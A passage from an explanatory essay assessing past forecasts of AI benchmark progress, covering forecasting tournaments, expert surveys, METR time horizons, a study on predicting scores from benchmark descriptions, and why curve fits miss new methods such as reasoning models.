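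A year later the best forecasts were much more accurate. Steinhardt had registered his own in July 2022, and *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that both results fell near the middle of his distributions. The best MATH score, 69.6%, was slightly below his median, and the MMLU score was slightly above it. The public forecasting site Metaculus did about as well. The MMLU result again fell far outside the range expected by the paid forecasters in his contest. Steinhardt had told his readers in advance that their forecast looked too low, because simply combining two existing techniques should beat it.

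A larger study began the same year. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on a tournament with 169 participants, some of them specialists and some superforecasters, people with outstanding records on questions of many kinds. These are the probabilities that each group gave to what later happened:

| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
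| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The specialists did better in every row, but both groups thought the Olympiad result was very unlikely. The same participants were too optimistic about green hydrogen and capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not cautious about technology in general.

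Across all 38 settled questions, on AI and other subjects, individual participants failed to beat the two simple rules of assuming no change and extending the current trend. This is weak evidence that extending trends works for AI, because many of the questions concerned rare events or things that change slowly. On MATH, a forecast of no change would have been 43 points too low on 30 June 2022, although it would have been right until the day before.

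### Panels that still expect less

The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs a regular survey of specialists, superforecasters and members of the public. In late 2025 it asked them about LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of very difficult programming problems. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median specialist expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 had already scored 33% by the time the institute published these forecasts.

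The apparent error of about five years is based on a score from only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out under the institute's post. Four earlier models had each solved one, for a total of three different problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The forecast of 14% amounts to about two problems, three fewer than GPT-5.2 solved. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more out of 15 about one time in 20. The website also replaces its problems regularly, and later sets may be harder. The question counts the best score on any set, so the forecast for 2026 was still too low, but the result doesn't show that models made five years' progress in a few weeks.

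A better test came in spring 2026, when the Forecasting Research Institute asked about METR's 80% time horizon, the length of task that a model should complete four times out of five. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts for the end of the year of 3.4 hours from specialists, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. This exceeded the public's forecast and was within half an hour of the other two, with more than seven months left in the year.

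The specialists' median date for a horizon of eight hours was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2028. The specialists' forecasts imply a sharp slowdown. They expected the horizon to grow from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in the eight months to the end of 2026, then to take about four years to reach eight hours, though each step is a little more than one doubling. METR's past data showed no slowdown, so this part of the forecast came from the specialists' own judgement. There may be good reasons to expect one, such as limits on computing power or money.

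Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey, scores her own forecasts in public. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she reviewed ten predictions she had made in January, five of which she had considered about 80% likely and five about 20% likely. She concluded in August that AI was reaching such milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted. Several systems had earned perfect scores at the Mathematical Olympiad, and she thought AI had met her harder prediction about mathematics "in spirit". But no AI agent was close to organizing a wedding for 100 guests, and it was unclear whether one could manage a child's birthday party.

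Cotra notes that she chose tasks that were easy to specify, which favors AI. She also had two AI models do much of the scoring. She had made the opposite mistake about benchmarks in her forecasts for 2025. She later wrote on Planned Obsolescence that she had been "somewhat too bullish" about scores and much too pessimistic about revenue.

The errors therefore depend partly on who is forecasting. Respondents to the AI Digest survey had sought it out and mostly expected rapid progress, and their benchmark forecasts erred in both directions. The institute's specialists are a broader group, and their forecasts have mostly been too low. Anyone using such forecasts should consider who made them rather than assume that experts always underestimate AI.

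### Scores on a test that nobody has run

Benchmark designers would like to know how hard a benchmark will be before they pay for it. *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (Park, Mendes and colleagues, 2025) studied whether a language model can predict this from a written description alone. The researchers collected 2,290 results of GPT-4 and GPT-4o from published papers. For each result, another model described the task, the data, the scoring rule and the prompting method, leaving out the benchmark's name and all results. The predictor then guessed the score on a scale from 0 to 100.

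GPT-5 was the best predictor, with an average error of about 15 points. Guessing the average score every time would have given an error of 21 to 23 points, depending on the year of the papers. Seven doctoral students who tried 140 of the same predictions were off by about 20 points, only slightly better than guessing the average. Their small pilot mainly shows that the task is hard for people too.

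GPT-5 might have remembered some of the published results or found them online. When the researchers first let it search the web, about 70% of the papers containing the answers could be identified, so they replaced the web search with a tool that excluded those papers. To check for memory, they also had GPT-5 predict 79 results from papers too new for search engines to have indexed. The average error was again about 15 points, or 14 with search, so memory can't be the main explanation for its accuracy.

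An error of 15 points is too large for many decisions test designers have to make. A forecast with that error can't reliably distinguish a test on which the best model will start at 3% from one on which it will start at 18%, and the two suit different purposes. GPT-5 was better at predicting which of two otherwise identical versions of a test would be harder. That could help a designer choose between versions, especially if they differ a lot.

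In about a third of the 100 worst predictions, the predictor relied too much on the score that random guessing would give. In another third, it underestimated how errors build up over several steps. For example, a model with 90% accuracy per step fails most ten-step problems. The predictions are therefore likely to be least reliable for tasks with many steps, which makers of new benchmarks now favor.

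The study's predictions are also narrower than its title suggests. They cover two existing models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, on a new test, and GPT-5 could draw on many other results to estimate those models' general level. Nobody has used this method to show that a description of a benchmark is enough to predict how a future model will do on it.

### Naming the next method

Forecasts of a new method sometimes succeed. The State of AI Report, an investment firm's annual publication, predicted in 2020 that attention-based networks, the kind behind language models, would move into computer vision and set records there, and they soon did. The forecast was specific and dated, but it concerned a method that already worked in another field. By the firm's own count, 33 of the report's 69 forecasts from 2018 to 2025 fully succeeded. These covered companies, products and politics as well as research, so the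 total is weak evidence of how well anyone can predict methods in particular.

In June 2024, Patel's friends predicted reasoning models. Their forecast has the same form, since reinforcement learning had worked in games long before developers applied it to chains of thought. The friends gave no probability, and Patel didn't name them.

Steinhardt had nearly anticipated part of the idea two years earlier. When he predicted the 2023 score on MATH, he listed improvements that might raise it and estimated how much each would add. Two of them worked: better chain-of-thought reasoning, and a better way of combining many answers than taking the most common one. He later estimated that training GPT-4 on step-by-step solutions added about eight points. A better way of choosing among answers added about ten more, although that result didn't count because it used training data that the rules excluded.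 But Steinhardt treated these as modest improvements to existing models on one test. He did not predict that training models to reason would produce a new kind of system, and he had expected the gain from chain-of-thought to come while the model was answering, not from training.

By May 2024, Ruan and colleagues had found that chain-of-thought prompting helped stronger models much more than weaker ones on school arithmetic problems, and that they could predict this growing benefit from small models. The trend was weaker for a second technique, in which the model answers five times and takes a vote. A month later, Greenblatt said that his ARC solver would improve with more computation. From these findings together, a reader could have guessed that letting models reason at length would become increasingly useful. But Ruan and colleagues were measuring a technique that people already used, so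 their curves could show how its benefit would grow, but not what a company would do with it.

A good fit can't replace that kind of guess. Suppose a company's yearly models score 2%, 5%, 12%, 27% and 50% on a test. These scores lie almost exactly on an S-curve, which predicts 73% for the sixth model. If the company finds a method worth two extra years of progress, the sixth model scores 95%. If the old method stops working and nobody finds a new one, the sixth model scores 50% again. The curve fits the first five scores equally well in all three cases. A forecaster who based the margin of error on the distance between those scores and the curve would give a very narrow range around 73%.

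In Ruan and colleagues' equations, a new method has new values of θ and ν, which researchers can estimate only by testing models that use the method. The relation between capability and score can also change. Ruan and colleagues had to fit a separate curve for chain-of-thought answers, which put more weight on general knowledge and programming than the curve for direct answers did.

Pimpale and colleagues had fitted their formula almost entirely to models from before o1, and warned that it might underestimate reasoning models. The results on Cybench and RE-Bench fit that warning. The result on SWE-bench Verified doesn't, possibly because of the benchmark's faulty tasks. The AI Digest survey is a more direct example, because o3 was announced while it was open. The median forecast for FrontierMath was about 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and about 10% above it afterwards.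 Most forecasters had not allowed for the new method in advance, but they adjusted quickly once they had seen its score.

Forecasts of an average across many benchmarks hold up better when AI methods change. The Rosetta Stone forecast, which used data ending just after o1-preview, was only slightly too low a year later. Forecasts of a single benchmark are much riskier, as the jump in MATH scores from 7% to 50% shows.

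Forecasters can allow for such leaps without knowing what will cause them. Steinhardt learned from his own record to leave room for "other" improvements that he hadn't thought of. A reader of his first review suggested looking at how fast scores had risen on earlier benchmarks in the year after their release. On LAMBADA, a language test the reader gave as an example, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. By that standard, the forecasters of 2021 should have considered a score of 50% on MATH a real possibility.
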